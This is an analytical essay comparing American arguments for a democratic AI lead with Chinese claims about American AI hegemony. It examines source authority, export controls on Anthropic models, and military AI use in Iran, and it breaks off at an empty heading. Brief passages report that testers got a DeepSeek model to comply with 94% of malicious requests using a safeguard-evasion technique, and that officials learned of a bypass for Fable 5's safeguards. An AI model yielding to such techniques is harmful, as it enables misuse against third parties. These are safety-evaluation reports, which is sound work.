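# Chinese claims that AI is safer with China in the lead, and what they do to the case for a democratic lead

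## The two opposed claims and how to compare them

Laboratories in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In each country, officials, executives and commentators argue that the world would be in danger if the other came to dominate the technology. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, states the American argument in *2028*, a policy paper it published in May 2026: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The paper also quotes a Chinese view of the American lead. After Anthropic gave selected partners a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while its rival had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

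The analyst was only voicing alarm about a capability. Chinese leaders, diplomats and state media often go further. They usually call American conduct "AI hegemony", meaning the use of a technological lead to control other countries' access to AI and to set the rules, and they commonly present China as the power that steadies the world. This position may be less of a mirror image of the American claim than it first appears, because saying that a rival must not dominate is different from saying that one's own country should lead. A reader who conflates the two will think the Chinese and American claims match even if they don't. If they do match, each country believes that the world will be safer with itself in the lead, and they cannot both be right. That would be awkward for anyone whose case for an American lead rests on confidence in American judgment.

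### The argument for a democratic lead

The democratic-lead argument is that the United States and its allies should stay ahead in AI because the world is safer if they, and not China, lead. Advocates seldom lay out its steps in order, but Anthropic's paper contains all of them, and they come to seven premises:

1. AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states and to let governments repress their own people on a scale that was never possible before.
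2. The political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use.
3. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), if it led, would use AI for repression and for military advantage over democracies.
4. Democratic governments would use the same position more responsibly.
5. A close race makes companies and governments less careful, so a wide lead is safer than a narrow one.
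6. The United States and its allies can obtain a wide lead and keep it.
7. A country that is well ahead can draw its rival into cooperation on safety more easily than a country that is level with it.

If all seven hold, the United States and its allies have good reason to get well ahead and stay there. That conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the effort to pull ahead will not frighten the rival into added haste and risk-taking that outweigh the benefits of the lead. Anthropic discusses Beijing's likely response mainly in terms of chip supply and deterrence, and says little about that possibility.

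Most of the paper's evidence about political conduct concerns the CCP. In Xinjiang, in far western China, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress ethnic minorities. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to enforce their rule, and Anthropic worries that AI will remove that need. The company also points to the Chinese military, which has bought commercial Chinese models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This evidence of present behavior supports the prediction about repression inside China fairly well, but it supports predictions about the rest of the world less well. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. That is a real harm, but selling tools to a willing government is quite different from imposing one's rule on an unwilling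 one.

Anthropic offers little support for the companion premise, that democracies would use the same power responsibly, beyond the principle that the responsibility ought to rest with elected governments. It also asserts, more than it shows, that the country where the best models are built shapes the rules. Its own remarks on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken this claim. Anthropic warns that users can remove any safeguards the developer put in these models. If so, the developer's country has rather little control over how people elsewhere use them. The claim is more plausible for models that companies keep on their own servers, where the provider can cut off a customer or a whole country.

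Whether a wide lead is attainable is a factual question. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies might extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese use of overseas data centers and prevent distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Its paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with the idea that only the next two years count. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a similar two-scenario essay in January 2025, which expected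 transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. The shift to a later date weakens the argument for urgency, but it does less damage to the premise that such systems are coming and will matter, which does not depend on the exact year.

The argument is older than Anthropic's paper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of it in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He put the military premise far more strongly than the paper does, arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three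 years in superintelligence could be as decisive. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects this premise with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough for world domination. The essay notes that advocates of racing rarely use the term. Amodei, for example, had written of "robust military superiority", a much milder phrase.

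Aschenbrenner's main safety concern was time. He argued that a leader two months ahead would have no room to pause, while one two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment or move computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. He thought an early treaty was unrealistic because either side could easily break out of it. He proposed instead to wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety norms. The obvious difficulty is that Beijing would have to trust the winner to keep its side of the bargain when, on Aschenbrenner's own account, the winner could by then disarm it.

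Anthropic also supports the idea of negotiating from the lead, but it expects an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. It supports talks with Chinese safety experts in the meantime. The paper's timing was still pointed, since it came out while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted.

Four of the seven premises apply equally to China: AI will bring great power, its home country will shape the rules, close races lead to carelessness, and it is better to bargain while ahead. A Chinese strategist could accept all four and conclude that China should lead. A two-year Chinese lead would give Chinese laboratories the same time for caution that Aschenbrenner wanted for American ones. The argument favors the United States because of the other three premises, two about how the CCP and democratic governments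 would behave and one practical claim that the United States is better placed to win. Any Chinese counterclaim therefore bears mostly on the two premises about how governments would behave.

Some American versions of the claim don't appeal to democracy at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." Read literally, this rules out Britain, France and Japan as well as China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the line and traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the article, technology companies then used the race to argue against regulation and for military contracts. The Biden administration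 restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, partly out of concern that whoever first reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but changed the goal to spreading American technology as widely as possible.

Transformer stresses how much the people who tell this story have benefited from it. Aschenbrenner, for instance, started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and the fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Such an interest is a reason to check their argument but not to reject it, and the article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. The same applies to Chinese officials and companies, who also stand to gain if foreigners believe them.

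### Mirror-image beliefs and the self-exception

Psychologists described a similar pattern during the Cold War. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born Cornell psychologist who grew up in the United States speaking Russian, toured the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960, shortly after it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. He had come to meet fellow scientists, but because he had no official guide, he also talked with ordinary people on public transport and in parks, shops and restaurants. Some of them approached him, but he suspected that people who seek out foreigners might be unusual, so he chose others by an arbitrary rule fixed in advance.

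He published his account in 1961 as *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*. He reported that the Soviet picture of the United States was "curiously similar to our view of them," and found five matching images. People on each side believed that the other country was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most of those people did not really sympathize with the regime, that it would not keep its word, and that its policy verged on madness. He explained this partly by saying that people tend to sort others into good and bad, and then see in a country only the traits that fit. Threat and stress strengthen the habit. Psychology textbooks still teach the idea. *Elements of Conflict* calls such images diabolical and finds it ironic that each party demonizes the other in much the same terms.

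The evidence was thin by the standards of a survey. Bronfenbrenner held and interpreted the conversations himself, and the people he met had reason to be careful with a foreigner in a police state. A later State Department report on informal talks with Soviet visitors to an American exhibition lists the same hazards: speakers who were less than candid, a crowd that did not represent the public, and impressions in place of structured interviews. It still describes the material as valuable. Bronfenbrenner also had no matching set of conversations with Americans, so he relied on what he knew of opinion at home. His background helped him and may have influenced what he heard. In an interview for the Society for Research in Child Development, he recalled a senior Soviet psychologist telling him that he was really a Russian, and said he had discovered in himself "these other pieces that other Americans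 didn't have." But he had visited the country nine times since 1960 by the time *Time* reviewed his book on Soviet and American child-rearing.

The concept of mirror-image beliefs is still useful despite these limits. Two rivals hold mirror-image beliefs when each sees itself as peaceful and the other as the threat, so their beliefs match once the names are swapped. The match doesn't settle whether either belief is true. In September 1939, Germany and Poland each called the other the aggressor, and Poland was right. But the fact that people hold such a belief, even with great conviction, is weak evidence for it, since people on the wrong side of a conflict tend to hold one too.

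None of Bronfenbrenner's five images includes the belief that one's own country should be stronger. A person can see a rival as an aggressor and want only to be left alone. Going from fearing a rival's power to approving of one's own involves a different habit of mind, the self-exception, which means judging a kind of power dangerous in others' hands while treating it as safe in one's own.

A self-exception may be justified, depending on the reason for it and in particular on whether that reason could ever count against the person who gives it. Aschenbrenner comes close to facing this problem when he writes that anyone holding superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and that he does not know what the right values are. He favors democracies because they have ways of correcting their mistakes. An outsider can examine that reason, and it would count against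 an American government that escaped its courts and elections. Anthropic likewise says it is concerned about powerful authoritarian systems in general, a rule that names no country. Bessent's sentence contains no reason or rule that could count against the United States, whatever it did.

China has long answered the charge by saying that it will never seek hegemony. Deng Xiaoping, later China's paramount leader, went further at the United Nations in 1974. He told the General Assembly that if China ever became a superpower and bullied other countries, the people of the world should expose and oppose it. Few politicians have said this so plainly about their own country. But China was then poor and had little power to dominate others, so renouncing hegemony meant giving up little.

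### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Statements about the AI rivalry include at least four separate claims. The table gives each in general form, along with its American and Chinese versions.

| Claim | General form | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger claim | The rival's dominance in AI would endanger the world. | A Chinese lead would spread repression and upset the military balance. | American dominance is AI hegemony and threatens other countries. |
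| No-monopoly claim | No single country should dominate AI. | Neither the United States nor China should control AI alone. | AI should not belong to one country or a small club. |
| Stewardship claim | Our country handles AI more responsibly than the rival does. | American laboratories test their models more and disclose more. | China shares its technology and respects other countries' choices. |
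| Lead claim | The world is safer if our country is ahead in AI, so it should get or stay ahead. | The United States and its allies should stay ahead of China. | China should get ahead of the United States. |

People often make several of these claims together, but a person can hold each without the next. For example, the danger claim does not commit anyone to the no-monopoly claim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 treats China as a threat and opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", so the administration objected to Chinese dominance but not to dominance itself. A Chinese official could likewise object only to American dominance, and a speech attacking American hegemony does not show otherwise.

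Opposing any monopoly on AI does not imply that one's own country behaves better, either. A diplomat from Brazil or Kenya may want AI spread among many powers because it is unwise to depend on the goodwill of a single state, which is the traditional argument for a balance of power. A Chinese diplomat can make the same argument without mentioning China's merits.

The stewardship claim is a comparison that can be checked against evidence. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures favor American laboratories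 on resistance to misuse, but they have little bearing on which government would be more restrained with a large military advantage. A reader could also accept them and still prefer that neither country lead, perhaps because a rough balance keeps both in check or because a joint body could oversee both.

To get from stewardship to the lead claim, an advocate has to add that being ahead turns good conduct at home into safety abroad, and that trying to get ahead will not do safety more harm than good. The lead claim also depends on a particular reason for wanting the lead, that it would make the rest of the world safer. Governments want to be ahead in technology for growth, jobs, prestige and defense, and they can pursue all of these without believing that they are helping other countries. The State Council's 2030 goal is therefore not a lead claim on its own, and neither is the statement by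 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, that winning means a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

Only the lead claim exactly mirrors the democratic-lead argument. The danger claim mirrors the argument's premise about what the CCP would do, and the stewardship claim mirrors its premise that one's own side can be trusted with power. The no-monopoly claim has no counterpart in the argument and is closer to a rebuttal, because if it is right, no country, including China, should have the commanding position that Anthropic wants for democracies.

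The two danger claims can both be true, because American dominance and Chinese dominance might each be dangerous, and someone who believes both has a good argument for the no-monopoly claim. The two lead claims can both be false, but they cannot both be true, since the world cannot be safer with each country ahead of the other. If Chinese texts turn out to contain mostly danger and no-monopoly claims, the two governments disagree about whether any country should be in charge, whereas lead claims would mean they disagree about which country it should be.

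The lead claim and the no-monopoly claim can be combined, with some care. A country can have the best models without controlling anyone else's access to them, for instance by publishing the weights, so a Chinese author can hope that China will be ahead and also condemn monopoly without contradicting himself. Such passages are easy to misread in English because a translator may use "lead" for three different Chinese words: 领先 (being ahead), 引领 (showing the way) and 主导 (playing the dominant part).

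The opposite mistake is to see Chinese claims as matching American ones because one expects them to. Transformer argues that American policymakers have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. The AI+ Initiative, China's plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Even the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) can simply mean general-purpose AI, so an American who reads it as a declaration that China is racing toward a decisive weapon is basing much of that reading on his own assumptions.

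### Who speaks for China, and with what authority

A statement about AI from Xi Jinping is a different kind of evidence from the same statement by a professor in Shanghai. Xi is general secretary of the CCP, head of state and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Officials below him repeat the language of his speeches, so the speeches are the best guide to the official position. When Xi addresses the party's leadership, he is telling officials what to do, but when he addresses foreigners, as in his July 2026 speech on AI, he is also trying to win them over. Formal plans from the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, are nearly as authoritative as his speeches and often more informative, because they direct ministries and money. On general AI, the five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a commitment to "explore development paths", and that cautious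 phrase is better evidence of the official position than excited newspaper columns, however many there are.

The foreign ministry comes next on questions of international policy. In its formal documents, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it sets out China's position to other governments. A spokesperson's reply at a press briefing is also official, but it usually responds to something Washington did that week and may reflect the dispute of the day more than long-term aims. The ministry also has limited influence over what China builds, less than economic planners, technology regulators and the military have.

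*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and its articles vary in authority. Editorials and unsigned commentaries rank highest. Foreign-policy commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a pun on "voice of China", convey a line the party wants readers to hear, in sharper language than diplomats normally use. Signed articles carry the authority of whoever signed them, so when the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, compared AI in the paper to the steam engine and electricity, as Transformer reports, the comparison carried the agency's authority. An academic's guest column has passed an editor and very likely a censor, so it expresses acceptable opinion but not policy.

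The army newspaper, *PLA Daily*, belongs to the Central Military Commission. It is a strong source on how Chinese officers think about American military AI, but a weak one on diplomacy. Many of its longer articles are essays about future war by individual officers and military academics, who may be arguing for a larger budget or a favorite doctrine, as their American counterparts do.

State-linked research institutes are a step further from the leadership. The best known in this field is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Western analysts generally describe as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its researchers advise officials and write for the public. An article from CICIR is good evidence of the arguments that circulate near the security services, but outsiders can't tell from it which of those arguments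 the leadership has accepted.

University scholars have the least authority and the most room to differ. Some advise ministries, some take part in unofficial talks with Americans, and many do neither. They write under political limits, so their silence is hard to interpret. Still, they argue with one another and sometimes say outright what a diplomat would leave implicit. A bold lead claim from a single professor is therefore worth noting but easy to overrate. When the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba spoke of pursuing AGI, they were speaking for their firms.

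The American sources need to be sorted the same way. Bessent is a cabinet member, Anthropic is a private company with products to sell, and Aschenbrenner was a private citizen when he wrote his essay. Xi's statements are most comparable to the American president's, and an essay like Aschenbrenner's is most comparable to a Chinese scholar's work. Writers who compare the most alarming professor in Beijing with the most measured official in Washington, or the reverse, will find whatever contrast they were looking for.

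## The claim that American dominance is the danger

China's foreign ministry claimed in general terms that American dominance was dangerous before AI was at the center of the rivalry. In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, it published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which condemned American conduct in politics, war, economics, technology and culture. The part on technology mentions AI only in passing, as one of the fields in which the United States was tightening controls against China. Its main examples are the American campaign against Huawei and American trade pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s.

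Japan was a shrewd example because it was a democracy and a treaty ally, so the episode suggests that American alarm about Chinese technology may have less to do with China's political system than Americans say. The comparison is limited, because the dispute with Japan was about dumping and market access, whereas American officials justify the controls on China mainly by citing its military. The ministry ended by telling the United States to examine itself and stop bullying others, but it did not propose that China take over the American position.

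Chinese writers now give five main reasons for fearing American AI. Three were already in the 2023 paper: monopoly, military force, and the stretching of "national security" to justify holding rivals back. The AI boom added two more: that weak regulation leaves power with a few companies, and that Americans pursue AGI with nearly religious zeal.

*People's Daily* applied the older reasons to AI in two pieces in June 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on the technology. The first, on June 1, was fairly mild. The South China Morning Post's Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reported that the commentary called AI a new frontier for cooperation between the two countries and warned against dividing it into spheres of influence. Winston Churchill made the phrase "Iron Curtain" famous in 1946 by using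 it to describe Soviet conduct, but the commentary applied it to American investment restrictions, chip controls and limits on cloud computing. It blamed only "some people" in the United States, which did not necessarily include Trump.

The second piece, published on June 25 by People's Daily Online (2026), the newspaper's website, was harsher. It called talk of a "China AI threat" a new version of the old "China threat" narrative and quoted several Chinese experts saying so. It cited a report by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to praise American AI and present Chinese AI as a danger to jobs, privacy and children. Even this piece ended with an appeal for the two countries to work together.

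### The supervillain article

On the day that piece appeared, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke about chip controls at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that AI could create superpowers, and that whether it produced a superhero or a supervillain would depend on what people did with it. He added, "America is the superhero in this fight, and China is the supervillain." His words come from a news story that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted as *JUST IN* (2026).

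Liang and Hu (2026), in *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, turned the image around three weeks later. Their article appeared in English in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, so they were writing for foreigners, and with only their own authority. They dropped Mast's remark that the outcome depends on what people do. Their case against the United States has five parts:

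- OpenAI and Anthropic restrict users from China.
- On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" that the government had approved.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) worked with Anthropic to use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations.
- The American military used xAI's Grok in operations that struck about 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

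The first item is true but one-sided. Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China, but Chinese authorities also block ChatGPT and require companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public.

The export controls were real and unusually broad. They covered Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to keep users from that ability. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and would probably also work on public models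 the government had not restricted, such as GPT-5.5.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Liang and Hu describe them as temporary. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, for the German broadcaster DW, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

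Liang and Hu are less fair about GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) confirms that OpenAI first released the model on June 26 to only about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI complained at the time that such a process kept the best tools from those who needed them, including "global partners". But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that OpenAI would release the model to the public the next day. Liang and Hu's July 18 article gives the impression that the limits were still in force.

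They conclude that the United States is trying to preserve its supremacy by keeping other countries away from the best models. The two episodes only partly support this, because both measures also shut out most American users. The order on Anthropic did single out foreigners, though, and the first customers to regain access to Mythos 5 were a few American cybersecurity firms.

The claim about the NSA rests on a Financial Times report. Paganini summarized it in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026), writing that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency and that people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only helped set up the system. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the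 arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Liang and Hu credit the Financial Times but leave out these doubts.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the figure of 2,000 targets in a court declaration about the war with Iran. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Justice Department filed the declaration to help defeat a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers, so the government had a motive to make Grok look indispensable. Stanley did not explain what Grok had done in the fighting. In the passage quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, he credited the strikes to Maven Smart Systems, a military intelligence and targeting system that includes Grok as one component and previously ran on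 Anthropic's Claude. Central Command had announced more than 2,000 targets by early March, so the strikes certainly took place. Liang and Hu are accurate in writing that officials claimed the system had "assisted", but nobody outside the military can tell how much Grok contributed.

All five items therefore have a basis in fact, and the distortion comes mostly from what the article omits. The article is also less of a mirror image than its title suggests. Liang and Hu make a danger claim by casting the United States as the villain, and a stewardship claim by praising China for its open-weight models and its diplomacy. But they never cast China as the superhero or say that it should be ahead. They end by asking the United States to reflect on its role, much as the foreign ministry did in 2023, and they write that both powers share responsibility for managing the risks.

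### Monopoly and exclusion

Cai and Wang (2026) make a more developed version of the monopoly argument in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), a Chinese journal article on AI strategy in Trump's second term. They argue that earlier administrations treated AI as a tool for national development, while Trump treats it as a part of state power and an expression of his own power. On their account, his government wants to draw other countries in more than to shut them out. It offers a complete package of American chips, data centers, models and standards to any country that accepts American export rules, and it has largely dropped the ideological test that Biden applied to partners. Once a country has built its infrastructure on the package, they argue, it cannot easily replace it, and an ordinary commercial relationship turns into dependence.

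This argument deserves more attention than the charge of hoarding, because the June 12 order, which Cai and Wang do not mention, showed how such dependence could work. One letter from the Commerce Secretary led to a shutdown that cut off customers in allied countries overnight. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, thought it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

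American officials reply that the order was about risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based it on its own evaluation of the danger of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Officials may well have been sincere about the risk, but a foreign customer would have lost access either way.

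"Monopoly" is still too strong a word. Cai and Wang cite a report for the US Congress that gives American companies 46% of global chip design and 72% of chip design software and licenses. That is a commanding position in parts of the supply chain, but not in models. Liang and Hu themselves report that Chinese models handle more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. One platform is a poor measure of the world market, but the figure fits poorly with a warning about American control. In an August interview in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai said that the two countries had not monopolized AI as a whole, since Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and others hold strong positions in equipment, materials and industrial software.

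China restricts access too. In the spring of 2026 its planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China, as Zhang (2026) noted in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney. Cai also listed China's position in rare earths as a possible constraint on American AI. The Chinese articles that condemn AI hegemony do not discuss this kind of leverage.

### National security and containment

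Chinese writers say that American officials invoke national security to justify containing China. Li Yan, an institute director at CICIR, told People's Daily Online that Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global position. She argued that blocking exchange is unpopular and goes against the way science advances, so some Americans try to win support for it by presenting Chinese AI as a security threat.

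She and the Americans hardly disagree about the aim of the policy. Mast said at the Hudson Institute that the United States could get further ahead if it kept its chips from China. Banks, speaking beside him, said selling them was like arming an enemy in wartime. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead, according to another story reposted by Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). These men openly want to hold China back, but they dispute that security is a pretext. Mast argues that computing power sold for civilian use in China is also available to the Chinese military, which is hard to refute for a general-purpose technology.

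The Chinese pieces also contain little about the conduct that American officials complain of. In April, Mast and House Intelligence Committee Chairman Rick Crawford accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology (*Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). People's Daily Online mentions only Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms obtained its data illegally, putting "illegally" in quotation marks but offering no rebuttal.

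American pressure has not grown as steadily as these articles suggest. By late June, Congress had passed neither Mast's chip bill nor Banks's. The Commerce Department had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the longest gap since 2008. Cai gave a more careful account in August. She described a policy that began by targeting particular firms such as Huawei, moved under Biden to the equipment and chips needed for frontier AI, and under Trump became a contest over whose technology the rest of the world adopts. She also noted that the "small yard" of technologies Biden promised to fence off kept growing.

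Chinese writers often add that the controls will fail. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in China Daily, called the attempt to restrict AI with old export rules "naive and futile". If that is right, the same rules seem less likely to secure American dominance. The claims that the controls will fail and that they secure American dominance are easier to reconcile if the dominance is over poorer countries, which cannot build their own substitutes as China can. Cai doubted that pressure would automatically make even China stronger. She expected higher costs first, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all.

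### Military use

The military argument has the most solid evidence. Cai and Wang write that American forces used Claude in 2026 for intelligence, target selection and battlefield simulation in operations in Venezuela and the Middle East. They also cite a ten-year, $20 billion army contract with the weapons company Anduril, and agreements in May that brought seven technology companies onto the military's most secret networks.

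Their most telling example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", as Kahn also reported. Cai and Wang conclude that Trump cares more about the security of his power than about the safety of the technology. The episode counts against the premise that democratic governments would use powerful AI responsibly, because a government punished a company for asking for restraint. But Anthropic was able to challenge the designation in federal court, which Cai and Wang don't mention.

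American commanders reply that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. He also said AI tools cut work from hours or days to seconds. Human control answers the fear of machines choosing targets by themselves, but it does little for someone who worries about how often and how easily the United States uses force. Mast was blunter about the purpose, telling a hearing that dominance in AI could decide "who strikes first", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks*.

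The Chinese side omits an obvious subject, its own military's use of AI. Liang and Hu contrast American strikes with the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China urged all countries to be prudent about military AI. This compares American conduct in war with a Chinese policy statement. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its record offers little evidence of how it would use AI in one.

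### Weak regulation and the power of companies

In *China champions global AI cooperation while US pushes for dominance*, an article on a state-run website, Li and Li (2025) say that private companies lead the American AI industry with minimal oversight and that their closed models entrench a technological monopoly. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) likewise accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of keeping the gains from AI within a handful of firms.

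This was largely right about federal policy in 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and in December he told the Justice Department to examine state laws that might hold the industry back. The states have been much more active. Cai and Wang count 1,561 AI bills introduced in 45 states in the first three months of 2026. The contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones is also oversimplified, because Trump's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models.

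Chinese authors disagree about who holds the power in the United States. Li and Li think the companies do. Cai and Wang think the state has absorbed the companies into its strategy by appointing technology executives to senior posts, clearing obstacles for firms that serve its aims and restraining those that get in its way. The administration's treatment of Anthropic supports Cai and Wang's view, although its reluctance to impose binding rules on the rest of the industry fits Li and Li's.

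The complaint about weak regulation became harder to defend in June, when the American government restricted powerful models on safety grounds and Chinese writers called it hegemony. A critic could consistently want public rules that treat Americans and foreigners alike and still object to secret orders based on nationality. Anthropic objected on similar grounds, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Liang and Hu do not make this distinction. Cai and Wang explain both the weak regulation and the June restrictions by arguing that Trump loosens rules when a company adds to his power and tightens them when the company might threaten that power. However, almost any American policy would fit this theory.

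American officials partly concede the point about regulation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had needed no permission to release GPT-5.6 and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies." Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks before, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. But the arrangement sounds less voluntary because Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not cooperate.

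### The pursuit of AGI

Li and Li also write that the United States pursues AI with "an almost religious fervor", hoping to reach AGI and fearing that China will get there first. The description fits some people in Silicon Valley, and arguably Aschenbrenner's essay, but it fits Washington less well. Mast argued for staying ahead on practical grounds, saying that even a six-day lead could let a country find and fix its software flaws before an enemy exploited them. CIA Director John Ratcliffe's comparison of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons is alarming, but it reflects military planning more than faith.

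The ambition is Chinese as well as American. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on cooperation over AI safety, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) points out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, have both recently spoken in public about AGI. She finds this hopeful because they and their American counterparts also spoke of preparing for its risks. Cai rejected the division between an America obsessed with the frontier and a China interested in applications as "excessively binary".

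Li and Li do not explain why zeal for AGI would endanger anyone else. They treat it mostly as a symptom of American anxiety about losing technological hegemony. A better argument would be that people who believe the first country to build AGI wins everything have a reason to cut corners on safety and to stop a rival at almost any cost. Many Americans who worry about AI would agree, but the argument applies equally to any Chinese leader who came to share that belief.

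## The claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer

Even if American dominance is dangerous, it does not follow that the world would be safer with a stronger China. That takes a separate argument about China's own conduct. Chinese authors have one, but they usually spread it over several texts and leave the last step to the reader. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The Chinese state develops AI and guards against its dangers at the same time, without sacrificing one to the other.
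2. It keeps AI controllable.
3. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which stops a few countries or firms from monopolizing the technology.
4. China supplies the world with public goods in AI and works through the United Nations.
5. A stronger China therefore steadies the world.

The first four steps are stewardship claims, and the fifth comes close to a lead claim.

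### Three versions of the case

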